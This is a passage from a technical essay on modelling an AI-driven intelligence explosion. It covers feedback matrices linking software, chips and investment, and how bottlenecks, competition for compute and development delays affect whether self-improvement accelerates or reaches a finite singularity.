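The size of the increase affects the result. GATE divides tasks into 20 blocks when it assigns AI labour, and with the default settings, effective training compute must roughly double before AI can perform one more block. A 1 percent increase might therefore produce either no new automation or a sudden jump. A modeller should try several sizes and trust the result only where the response is proportional to the increase. The matrix includes investors' reactions if the program can choose a new spending plan after each change. Keeping the budget shares fixed limits the matrix to technology and production, which makes it easier to compare with the formulas.

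The matrix describes one date, and its entries change as automation spreads. It also contains only the links that the modeller built in. In the AI Futures Model, for example, computing power grows along a fixed path, so better software does not affect its growth. The corresponding entry is zero, however much AI helps chip designers in reality.

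## Bottlenecks and shared inputs that weaken the links

So far, the strength of a link has equalled the automation share f, however much AI labour a sector already has. This follows from the formula $E = L^{1-f}M^{f}$, which fixes how well AI work can substitute for human work. If the two are poorer substitutes than the formula implies, each link weakens as AI labour grows. The entries of the feedback matrix then shrink, and a system that starts above the threshold can later fall below it.

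### Why more AI labour weakens its own link

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (unrelated to the exponent on ideas in the capital example), measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. In the formula above, σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and when it is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

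Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the research effort of a laboratory that divides AI and human labour among its tasks as well as possible:

$$E = \left[f^{1/\sigma} M^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-f)^{1/\sigma} L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

This holds as long as each automated task gets at least as much labour as each human one. The link from AI labour to research effort is then

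$$\varepsilon_{E,M} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-f}{f}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{M}{L}\right)^{(1-\sigma)/\sigma}}.$$

With half the tasks automated and σ = 0.5, the link is L/(L + M). It is 0.5 when AI and human labour are equal and about 0.01 when there is 100 times as much AI labour as human labour. The table compares this with other values of σ, again with half the tasks automated. *GATE* uses σ = 0.61, with 0.83 as the top of its range.

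| AI labour relative to human labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Largest possible rise in effort, starting from equal | 2-fold | 3-fold | 30-fold | no limit |

The threshold result is sensitive to this. For the four loops that add up to 1.007, we can treat the automation shares as the current strength of each link. If AI labour doubles, AI learns no new tasks and σ is 0.5 everywhere, the links fall from 20, 40, 6 and 20 percent to about 11, 25, 3 and 11 percent, and the total falls to 0.575. With σ at 0.61, the total falls to 0.71.

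Economists call the scarce human tasks weak links, a term Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use in the subtitle of their 2026 working paper on automation, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*. Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2019 chapter on AI and growth, similarly argues that additional computing power for AI researchers is worth less when computing power grows faster than the human staff. If σ is well below 1, these bottlenecks are a serious objection to any forecast that holds the links between the feedback loops constant.

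Nobody has measured well how far σ is below 1. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how capital and labour replace each other in the economy as a whole. Research tasks inside an AI company could be quite different.

### Automation that keeps pace

The calculation above holds f fixed, but better AI also does more of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues use this to answer the weak-link objection in Corollary 4. The threshold still holds if automation advances fast enough, but acceleration eventually stops if some tasks can never be automated.

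Under the link formula, a link stays constant only if the ratio of human tasks to automated ones falls by 1 − σ percent for each 1 percent that AI labour grows relative to human labour. With σ = 0.5, keeping the link at 0.5 requires AI's share of tasks to rise from 50 to 91 percent while its labour grows 100-fold relative to human labour, and to 99 percent over the next 100-fold increase.

Bottlenecks may bind only after research effort has grown a great deal. If people keep a share h of the tasks forever, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most $h^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ times what the people could do alone. For σ = 0.5, that limit is 100 times if they keep 10 percent of tasks and 10,000 times if they keep 1 percent. For σ = 0, the limits are only 10 and 100 times. The two camps can therefore accept the same equations while disagreeing about how fast AI will take over the remaining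 tasks and what share people will keep permanently.

More automation alone also isn't enough, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks. If AI labour equals human labour and AI already does half the tasks, automating more of them adds nothing, because total labour stays the same. But with 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the automated share from 50 to 99 percent lifts research effort from about 4 to 101 times the human-only level.

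Tadepalli turns this into two conditions for an explosion in software alone, with chips and researchers fixed. First, the return to research, r, must exceed 1 for the amount of AI research work each chip does on tasks AI has already taken over. Second, a separate r must exceed 1 for the ceiling that the remaining human tasks put on research effort. A surplus in one return cannot make up for a shortfall in the other, because the slower of the two quantities ends up determining research effort.

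He estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07 and the return for the human ceiling at 3.45. The second figure is based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. He fits a curve to the lengths of METR's 96 timed tasks and finds that AI takes over about 60 percent of the work people still do each time the horizon doubles. He attributes 46 percent of horizon growth to software and the rest to chips.

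When he draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of cases, which he stresses is a share of draws and not a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the variation in the outcome. Uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2 percent, because even with σ = 0 and everything else at his baseline, the return for the human ceiling would still be about 1.35.

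On these numbers, weak links don't stop a software explosion. But this result depends on the assumption that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. If a short task resists automation for some other reason, such as nobody being able to write down what a good result looks like, it remains a weak link however long the horizon gets. METR's suite probably contains few such tasks, because METR has to be able to score the tasks it includes.

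### Growth spurts and narrow capabilities

AI can also speed up only one part of model development, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce growth spurts. In their example, the compute needed for training is the sum of what two processes use, and AI helps improve only one of them. The effect of that process on overall efficiency equals its share of total compute, which falls as the process uses less.

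Some illustrative numbers show how a spurt ends. Let the process respond to its own past progress with an elasticity of 0.6 and to overall efficiency, through better AI, with 1.6. If its share of the cost is s, overall progress accelerates as long as

$$0.6 + 1.6\,s - (1-s) > 1.$$

The last term on the left is the loss from the shrinking share. At a share of 90 percent, the left side is 1.94, far above the threshold of 1. It falls below 1 once the share drops to about 54 percent, and by then overall efficiency has improved about 4.6-fold. Progress then slows, and the total gain cannot exceed tenfold because the other process has not become more efficient. An observer who measured the loop at the start would correctly conclude that progress was accelerating but would not foresee this limit.

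Spurts can also be limited because little room for improvement is left. Software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, for example, can double that use only once more. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

There is a little evidence that gains run out early. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than the gains from human work, which cost roughly $2,500 per 1 percent increase in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, so it is weak evidence of how newer agents would do on a broader problem.

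An accelerating software loop may still not speed up the other loops. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The software loop needs only the narrow ones. Suppose its total elasticity is 1.2, and each 1 percent improvement in algorithms also reduces their effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. Algorithmic progress then accelerates, but broad capabilities improve at a falling rate, since 1.2 − 0.3 is below 1.

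If AI speeds up only easily checked fields such as programming and mathematics, the feedback matrix entry from software to capital shrinks, while the entry from software to itself stays the same. The economic loop can then no longer make up for a shortfall in the software loop. The same holds for the chip loops if the narrow skills don't carry over to chip design. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but that it could still spill over into other fields, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

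### Do researchers and computing power replace each other?

AI research also needs chips for experiments, but Tadepalli's model leaves out this need. If more and better researchers can make up for running fewer experiments, a software explosion is possible with a fixed number of chips. If they can't, the growing number of AI researchers will have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive how the condition for an explosion depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research computing power and researchers. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r > 1. If σ is below 1, it requires the diminishing-returns parameter β to be negative, which they consider implausible because software progress would then accelerate even with a human team of constant size.

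They estimate σ from how companies responded to price changes. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes. The data cover 27 company-years across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Wages come from financial statements where available and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites.

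The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, depends on how the computing input is measured. With raw computing power, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. The other version assumes researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so it uses research computing power divided by training computing power. This gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

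Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research computing power, so they set it to one third of training computing power for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments is therefore constant by construction, and training computing power appears on both sides of the second regression, which pulls σ towards zero. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power and final training runs took 10 percent. The definitions may differ, but the gap casts doubt on the assumption of a constant ratio.

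The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how computing prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculate prices differently, the estimate drops to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and notes that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

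The two versions change the matrix differently. If raw computing power and researchers work in fixed proportions and computing power is the scarce input, extra AI researchers add nothing to software research, and the software loop in the four-loop example falls from 0.4 to 0. Better chips still help. With r = 1 for software, 1 percent better software raises chip quality by 0.3 percent through chip research, and those chips raise software by 0.3 percent, so the bottleneck replaces the loop inside software with one that runs through both sectors.

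If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, more chips may not help software research. When the computing power for research and for training both double, researchers can run the same number of large experiments as before.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A new algorithm may also outperform older ones only when it has more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and compared how much computation each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the individual savings would give 21.7.

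The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, on which current language models are built. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. This switch and a later change in how developers balance model size against training data together account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

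The test models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier fitted models to published results and found that changes in how algorithms scale contributed a negligible amount. The advantage of Gundlach and colleagues' study is its controlled comparisons, but its models were much smaller than the ones in dispute.

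If they are right, the gain that software brings on a fixed number of chips depends on how many chips there are, a possibility that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also raises. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T,$$

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computing power. With T = 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing. The link from algorithms to capability is 1 until algorithms get ahead of the chips, and then 0. At the same point, the link from computing power to capability rises from 1 to 2. A software loop would stall there on its own, while a system that also produced more or better chips could continue.

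This also matters for the two conditions on software alone. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency progress. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year in natural logarithms, roughly a 2.5- to 3.2-fold annual gain. The fourth, 0.09, comes from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues and counts only gains that don't depend on scale. Using only that estimate would cut the return for efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.1. Tadepalli gives most credence to the cost of running models, which the training experiments didn't measure.

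Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. With a fixed number of chips, developers or their AI systems might search for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody has seen a leading company try it for long enough to know whether it works.

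### Loops that compete for chips, power and money

Competition for shared inputs can make links negative, whereas the examples so far only weakened them or set them to zero. An AI company uses the same chips to train models, run experiments, operate AI researchers and serve customers, so chips that go to one use are unavailable for the others.

Sharing chips is not by itself a problem for the matrix. If every use gets a constant share of the chips, 1 percent more chips means 1 percent more for each. Sharing becomes a problem when progress in one sector changes the shares. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That left a smaller share for other uses.

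In the earlier example, software and chips were together above the threshold, with spillovers of 0.5 and diminishing returns of 1 for software and 0.2 for chips. Suppose software research uses 60 percent of a company's chips and chip research the other 40 percent, and that both kinds of research respond to computing power with an elasticity of 0.5. Each 1 percent improvement in software leads managers to give software research 0.3 percent more chips, which leaves chip research with 0.45 percent fewer.

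The spillover from software to chip research falls from 0.5 to 0.275. Software gains from its extra chips, which lowers its diminishing returns to 0.85. The product of the spillovers is about 0.14, less than the 0.17 product of the diminishing returns, so the pair is below the threshold. If managers moved more than about 0.67 percent of chips from chip research to software for each 1 percent improvement in software, the spillover from software to chip research would be negative.

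Several results about non-negative matrices then fail. Reverse the sign of one spillover in the original example, so that better chips slow software progress:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 2.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are about ±1.12i. Their absolute value is 1.12, the same as before, so a test based on the spectral radius would still indicate a takeoff. That result is wrong because software growth can only fall, and chip growth eventually falls too.

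When both spillovers are −0.5, each technology slows the other down, but even the product rule gives the wrong answer because the two negatives multiply to 0.25, which is above 0.2. The matrix has a real eigenvalue of 1.12, but in the corresponding mix of growth rates, one technology improves and the other gets worse.

Other scarce inputs, such as power and money, also create negative links. If a region's electricity supply is fixed, additional chips can't run, and the chip production loop loses its link to computing power. Chips that do more computation per watt would still help, so the chip technology loop keeps working. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Spending also involves a tradeoff, since a dollar spent on software research can't also buy chips. Fixing the budget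 shares in GATE before disturbing the simulation removes the negative links caused by this competition for money.

A modeller who wants to keep them has to replace the eigenvalue test with two checks. The first is whether some mix of positive growth rates makes all sectors accelerate at the same rate. If so, the equations have a solution that reaches infinity. The second is whether the system moves towards that mix from its actual starting point, which usually takes a simulation to determine.

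## Loops that run at different speeds

The matrix test shows whether a gain grows or fades as it passes around the loops, but not how quickly. The speed depends on each loop's generation time, the time one trip around it takes. Generation times don't affect whether a system is above the threshold, but they largely determine the pace once it is.

Epidemiologists separate the same two questions. *A practical generation-interval-based approach to inferring the strength of epidemics* treats the reproduction number as an epidemic's strength and the growth rate as its speed. The two are linked by the generation interval, the time between a person becoming infected and infecting someone else. If every case causes two more, cases double every three days with a three-day interval and every two weeks with a two-week interval.

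### The growth-rate equation

Suppose that a loop of strength ℓ takes T years per trip, so that the amount present now is ℓ times the amount present T years ago. If the amount grows at a constant rate g, it was smaller by a factor of $e^{-gT}$ at that time. Together these give $1 = \ell e^{-gT}$, or $g = \ln \ell / T$. When several loops pass through a common hub, their contributions add up:

$$1 = \sum_k \ell_k\, e^{-gT_k}.$$

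Demographers and epidemiologists call this the Euler–Lotka equation. They usually write it with an integral, because the interval varies from case to case. It has the same form as the hub equation behind the sum of loop strengths, with years in place of steps. At g = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the right side is the sum of the strengths. The right side falls as g rises, so g is positive exactly when the strengths add up to more than 1, whatever the delays are.

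Groups without a common hub need a matrix version, which *Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics* derives for groups with their own generation times. Each entry of the next-generation matrix is multiplied by a discount factor like $e^{-gT}$, and the growth rate $g$ is the value at which the largest eigenvalue of the discounted matrix equals 1.

A loop of strength 0.7 with a delay of half a year and another of strength 0.5 with a delay of four years are each subcritical, but their strengths add up to 1.2. Solving $0.7e^{-0.5g} + 0.5e^{-4g} = 1$ gives a growth rate $g$ of about 0.10 a year. The table shows what happens when the delays change and the strengths stay the same.

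| Delay of the 0.7 loop | Delay of the 0.5 loop | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 years | 0.10 | 6.9 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 0.36 | 1.9 years |
| 6 months | 2 years | 0.17 | 4.1 years |
| 3 months | 4 years | 0.11 | 6.2 years |
| None | 4 years | 0.13 | 5.4 years |

Speeding up the fast loop hardly increases growth, even if its delay disappears. The fast loop is subcritical by itself, so the slow loop limits how fast the system can grow. Once the fast loop's strength is above 1, it can sustain growth by itself. If its strength were 1.3 instead of 0.7, the system would grow at 0.61 a year with the slow loop and at 0.52 without it.

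The AI loops act on growth rates, not numbers of cases, so a solution of 0.10 means the rate of improvement itself rises by about 10 percent a year. At that pace, software that improves by 50 percent a year would take about seven years to reach 100 percent a year.

Replacing the two delays with their average gives nearly the right growth rate. The average, weighted by loop strength, is 1.96 years, and a single loop of strength 1.2 with that delay would grow at 0.093 a year. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, study the reverse problem of estimating the reproduction number from an observed growth rate. They show that setting all intervals equal to the mean gives an upper bound on that number. In this example the bound is 1.22, close to the true 1.2.

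The constant rate also takes time to appear, because the proportions between the groups have to settle first, as *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* points out for epidemics. Settling can take a long time when the loops have different delays. If the two loops start with 100 units, only the fast loop responds for the first three and a half years, and the number of new units per half-year falls to 8. The first return from the slow loop then raises it to 56, but it does not pass 100 again until year 13.

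The counterpart in a reactor is delayed neutrons, which make up less than 1 percent of its neutrons and appear seconds to about a minute after the fission that led to them. A normally operating reactor would be subcritical without them, so its power changes slowly enough for operators to control.

### How long the AI loops take

The best available figures are for the software loop. According to Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), training a leading model took about three months, and one to two years passed between frontier releases. The loop's generation time is the time it takes for an improvement in AI to make new research possible and for that research to produce a successor that researchers use. It is probably longer than the training run but may be shorter than the gap between releases,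 since researchers keep working while a model trains and can use it before the public does.

Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model need no new training run, so they take effect almost at once. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives delays ranging from seconds for redesigning the scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) to months for better pretraining and decades for a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on chips. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. In the growth-rate equation, these loops have almost no delay and little strength.

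| Loop | What takes the time | Rough generation time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, same model | Writing and testing new tools or prompts | Seconds at the shortest |
| Software, new model | Research, training and release | Months to about two years |
| Chip technology | Designing chips, developing manufacturing tools, replacing old chips | Up to decades for new lithography |
| Chip production | Building factories and their power supply | Years |
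| Economic | Earning or raising money, ordering chips, building data centres | Depends on spare chips and power |

Only the figures for training and releases describe observed practice, and they date from early 2025. The others are order-of-magnitude estimates, and several loops contain some paths that take much longer than others. For example, AI can help design a better chip for an existing manufacturing process, which takes far less time than inventing a new process. Even then, the improvement spreads gradually, because data centres keep their old chips for years.

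The speed of the economic loop is the hardest to estimate. A company that can rent idle chips turns revenue into computing power quickly, but one that needs a new data centre has to wait for a building, a grid connection and perhaps a power station. Investors can also pay for chips before the revenue exists, in which case the loop depends on their expectations. Neither Ord nor Forethought's note estimates the time from revenue to installed computing power, although modelling a joint takeoff requires this number as much as the strength of the loop.

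### Why reaching infinity takes ever shorter loops

Growth economists mostly use equations with instantaneous feedback, which produce hyperbolic growth whenever the loops are strong enough. Ord argues that these models conflate two kinds of explosive growth. One, which he calls singular, reaches infinity at a finite date. The other is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

The distinction exists even without delays. If capability A improves at a rate $\dot A = f(A)$, the time it takes to reach infinity is

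$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

For $f(A) = A^{r}$ with r above 1, where r is just an exponent, the integral is finite. For $f(A) = A \log A$, the integral is infinite, but A still grows doubly exponentially, which is faster than any exponential. Ord suggests this form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log A, which makes their combined output proportional to A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord nevertheless considers the range between exponential and singular growth narrow in models without delays, because a slight change in the returns is enough to leave it.

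With delays, the zone becomes the normal case. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time and their gains add up to more than any limit. If trip n takes 1/n of a year, capability remains finite at every date, even if each trip multiplies it by $2^{A}$. If trip n instead takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year and adds only 1/n to capability, capability reaches infinity. In this model, the slope of the capability curve can become infinite within a finite time only if the trips keep getting shorter.

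Accelerating growth therefore doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. If capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continues, it grows roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months. This never reaches infinity, although the first few months look like the start of a hyperbola. A shrinking doubling time doesn't prove it either, because each trip around a loop can take the same time but multiply capability by a larger factor than the last. Both conditions concern all future trips, so no measurement over a limited period can settle whether they hold.

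Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose AI does the work that keeps computers doubling in speed. Each doubling then doubles the speed of that AI, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many fit into four years. But chips need factories and experiments, which do not speed up in step with the AI that plans them.

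Forethought examines the same issue for training runs and finds that retraining does not stop software progress from accelerating. The note assumes that developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models smarter. By its median estimate, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, for a total of about six. In an aggressive case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows fast takeoffs the most.

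A second calculation in the note starts with AI that has just automated all software research and took 100 days to train. Software reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it, or 10 months with retraining if the first training run lasts 30 days. The version with retraining spends half of the computing power on training, so some of the extra time may come from a smaller research effort. Software still reaches infinity in both versions because neither limits how fast training can get. According to the note, retraining could slow the takeoff much more if developers cannot spread training across enough chips. If training has any minimum duration, Ord's first condition fails for every improvement that needs a new model.

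Ord considers such a minimum likely. In his sketch, progress is exponential at the pace of human researchers, speeds up as AI shortens the loops, becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off as improvements run out. The machine-speed phase is exponential because he assumes that each trip improves capability by a constant percentage, which corresponds to a total loop strength of exactly 1. With a total of 1.2, the percentage would grow by a fifth per trip, and growth would be doubly exponential until something else stopped it. Growth could be dangerously fast in either case, and Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would put a decade of human progress into each year.

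Infinity can also be an artefact of the scale. If a system's error rate on some kind of task falls to zero on a certain date, its average time between failures becomes infinite then, although nothing physically impossible has happened. Ord warns that METR's time horizon is such a measure, because an infinite horizon would mean only that AI can reliably complete the kinds of tasks in the test, whatever their length.

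### A delay in the continuous models

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, put a delay into the single software loop. AI labour depends on the software of D months ago, because a new idea helps research only after deployment, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on today's software:

$$\dot S(t) = c\,S(t)^{1-\beta}\,S(t-D)^{\eta}.$$

Writing B for $S^{\beta}$ removes the diminishing returns, as in the proof for ideas and capital, and leaves

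$$\dot B(t) = \beta c\, B(t-D)^{r}, \qquad r = \eta/\beta.$$

During any period of length D, the right side contains only values from the previous period, which are finite. B therefore stays finite throughout that period and, by the same argument, throughout every later one. The solution never reaches infinity, however strong the loop or short the delay. If r is above 1, the logarithm of S eventually grows exponentially at a rate of (ln r)/D, the same rate the growth-rate equation gives for one loop of strength r and delay D. Li and colleagues also show that nothing reaches infinity when ideas arrive at random times.

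They illustrate the result with an r of 1.386 and a delay of three months, which makes the logarithm of software quality double about every 6.4 months. Without the delay, and with software initially improving at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the equations give infinite software quality after about 17 months. With the delay and the same starting point, software is only about ten times better by then. These are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show how much of the explosive growth in a continuous model can come from leaving out a delay of one training run.

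Li and colleagues point out that the proof does not cover systems that also have an instantaneous channel, but the same argument can be extended to those systems. Over any period shorter than the delay, the delayed inputs are already fixed, so only the instantaneous loops can compound. The solutions can therefore reach infinity at a finite date only if those loops are supercritical by themselves. If software and chips pass the joint threshold only because of a delayed loop through new factories, growth accelerates but stays finite at every date.

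The equations without delays are a fair approximation while growth is moderate. In the growth model, a sector with a β of 1 that grows at 0.5 a year takes about two years to respond to the others, so a three-month delay adds little. If the sector grows twenty times as fast, its response time is about five weeks, and the delay becomes the main limit.

### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, covers both situations with one equation. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become at a given quality, and asks what happens to a small extra gain in capability. Three quantities matter:

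- The realized gain is the effect of more capable AI on later research productivity. It is the product of a potential gain a and the share χ of it that survives testing, integration and training into a successor.
- Frontier hardness σ is the rate at which direct research becomes less productive as capability advances. It corresponds to β and has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution.
- The delay τ is the time until an improvement comes back as higher research productivity.

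The share χ depends on the whole development process, not just on how autonomous the AI is. Even excellent code contributes little if it waits for weeks in a review queue, and a team with many people can have a high χ if they check and integrate AI work efficiently.

If capability is currently advancing at speed v, the extra gain ξ follows

$$\dot \xi(t) = -v\sigma\,\xi(t) + v\chi a\,\xi(t-\tau).$$

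The first term is the loss from a harder frontier and the second is the delayed feedback. The gain grows exactly when

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1.$$

This condition does not depend on the delay or on v, which multiplies both terms. In Burtsev's model, more money or chips therefore speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, because he treats them as outside inputs. If better AI generates the money for the additional chips, their effect belongs in the realized gain.

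Speed v and delay τ affect how fast an extra gain grows. With R at 1.2, vσ at 0.5 a year and a delay of half a year, the gain grows at 0.077 a year, compared with 0.10 without the delay. If research runs ten times as fast, the gain grows at 0.26 a year, compared with 1.0 without the delay. However fast research becomes, the rate cannot exceed ln R/τ, which is 0.36 a year here, so beyond a certain point only a shorter development cycle speeds up the feedback.

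Burtsev also simulates whole trajectories with a half-year delay and a frontier that becomes infinitely hard at a ceiling, so that every self-amplifying phase ends. He sets the version without feedback to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with broad competence, in 24 years, in line with expert surveys. Feedback that never becomes self-amplifying brings that date forward by about 2.7 years and the date of a higher level, superintelligence, by about 22. In the strongest scenario, AI reaches the two levels after 4.5 and 4.95 years. These scenarios differ only in the potential gain a. Burtsev chose the values of a, frontier hardness and the share χ to produce different kinds of behaviour, and no direct estimates constrain them yet. He chose the half-year delay as a plausible length for a development cycle.

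Burtsev's extension to several laboratories gives the same matrix test. The entry in row i and column j is the gain that laboratory j's improvements bring to laboratory i, divided by the frontier hardness that i faces. The spectral radius replaces R, so laboratories that are each subcritical can be supercritical together if enough of their advances spread. He proves this for a system without delays, and the matrix version of the growth-rate equation implies that delays do not change the threshold.

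Delays affect the trajectories. In one scenario, three laboratories share advances freely with a delay of half a year. In another, rival blocs put in 50% more effort, but advances take a year to feed back. The blocs reach general intelligence sooner, after 9.0 years rather than 9.8, but then take 4.5 years to reach superintelligence, compared with 2.8 for the open laboratories. The scenarios also differ in how strongly the actors affect one another, so the delay explains only part of the difference.

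To estimate R, Burtsev proposes measuring how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, what share of the potential gain reaches successor models, how long a development cycle takes, how productive research is for given resources, how quickly progress gets harder, and how much of an advance passes from one organisation to another. Current benchmarks test AI on research tasks but do not measure how an improvement changes the productivity of the next round of development. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. Cycle length should be the easiest of these quantities to obtain, because a company knows when it began work on a model and when its researchers started using it.

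## What measuring each loop separately can show

An AI company can measure how much its models speed up its own software research, and a chip manufacturer can measure the loop in its own factories, but neither learns much about the other's loop. Early measurements will therefore fill in only some entries of the matrix. As long as no entry is negative, even a partly filled matrix limits the possible values of the spectral radius.

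### Floors and ceilings

Raising one entry of a non-negative matrix never lowers its spectral radius. If an analyst enters zero for every link that nobody has measured, the spectral radius of the resulting matrix is therefore a lower bound on the true one. If researchers know only the self-terms, the lower bound is the largest self-term. If they know all the links among some of the groups, the joint factor of those groups is a lower bound.

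In the example with self-terms of 0.7 and 0.6, the self-terms give a floor of 0.7, but the true value is 1.04. In the three-group example, the self-terms give 0.5 and each pair gives 0.8, but the whole system has a factor of 1.1. A floor above 1 shows that the whole system is supercritical, because one supercritical part is enough to make it so. But however many loops researchers measure below 1, they can't certify the whole system as subcritical without also measuring the links between the loops.

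Researchers who have measured each loop separately can work out how strong the links between groups would have to be for a joint takeoff. In the two-group example, the product of the cross-terms has to exceed 0.12, so if a study shows that one link is at most 0.2, the other would have to be above 0.6. If one link is zero, the product is zero, and there is no need to measure the other. With more groups, the result depends on the product of the links around each closed loop.

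An upper limit on the spectral radius requires complete rows or columns. The spectral radius is at least the smallest row sum and at most the largest. In the two-group example, the row sums are 1.0 and 1.1. Because each group affects the other and the sums differ, the spectral radius lies strictly between them, so it is above 1. An investigator who knew only how many new cases appear in each group when both have equal numbers of cases could show that the system is supercritical, without separating infections within groups from infections between them. The column sums, 0.9 and 1.2, give looser limits that do not show whether the spectral radius is above 1.

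The theorem, due to the mathematician Lothar Collatz, also holds when the groups have unequal numbers of cases. For any mix with cases in every group, the spectral radius lies between the smallest and largest ratios of a group's next generation to its present one. In the simulated outbreak that began with 100 members of group 1, group 1 grew by a factor of 1.038 from the fourth generation to the fifth and group 2 by 1.044, so the spectral radius is between 1.038 and 1.044. These two factors don't determine any single entry of the matrix.

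### Following one group

Some questions need even less data. Roberts and Heesterbeek introduced a number for diseases where health authorities can act on only one kind of host, as Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003), in *A new method for estimating the effort required*, explain. Their type reproduction number is the average number of new members of group 1 that one member of group 1 leads to, either directly or through a chain that passes only through other groups. With two groups it is

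$$T_1 = k_{11} + \frac{k_{12}k_{21}}{1-k_{22}}.$$

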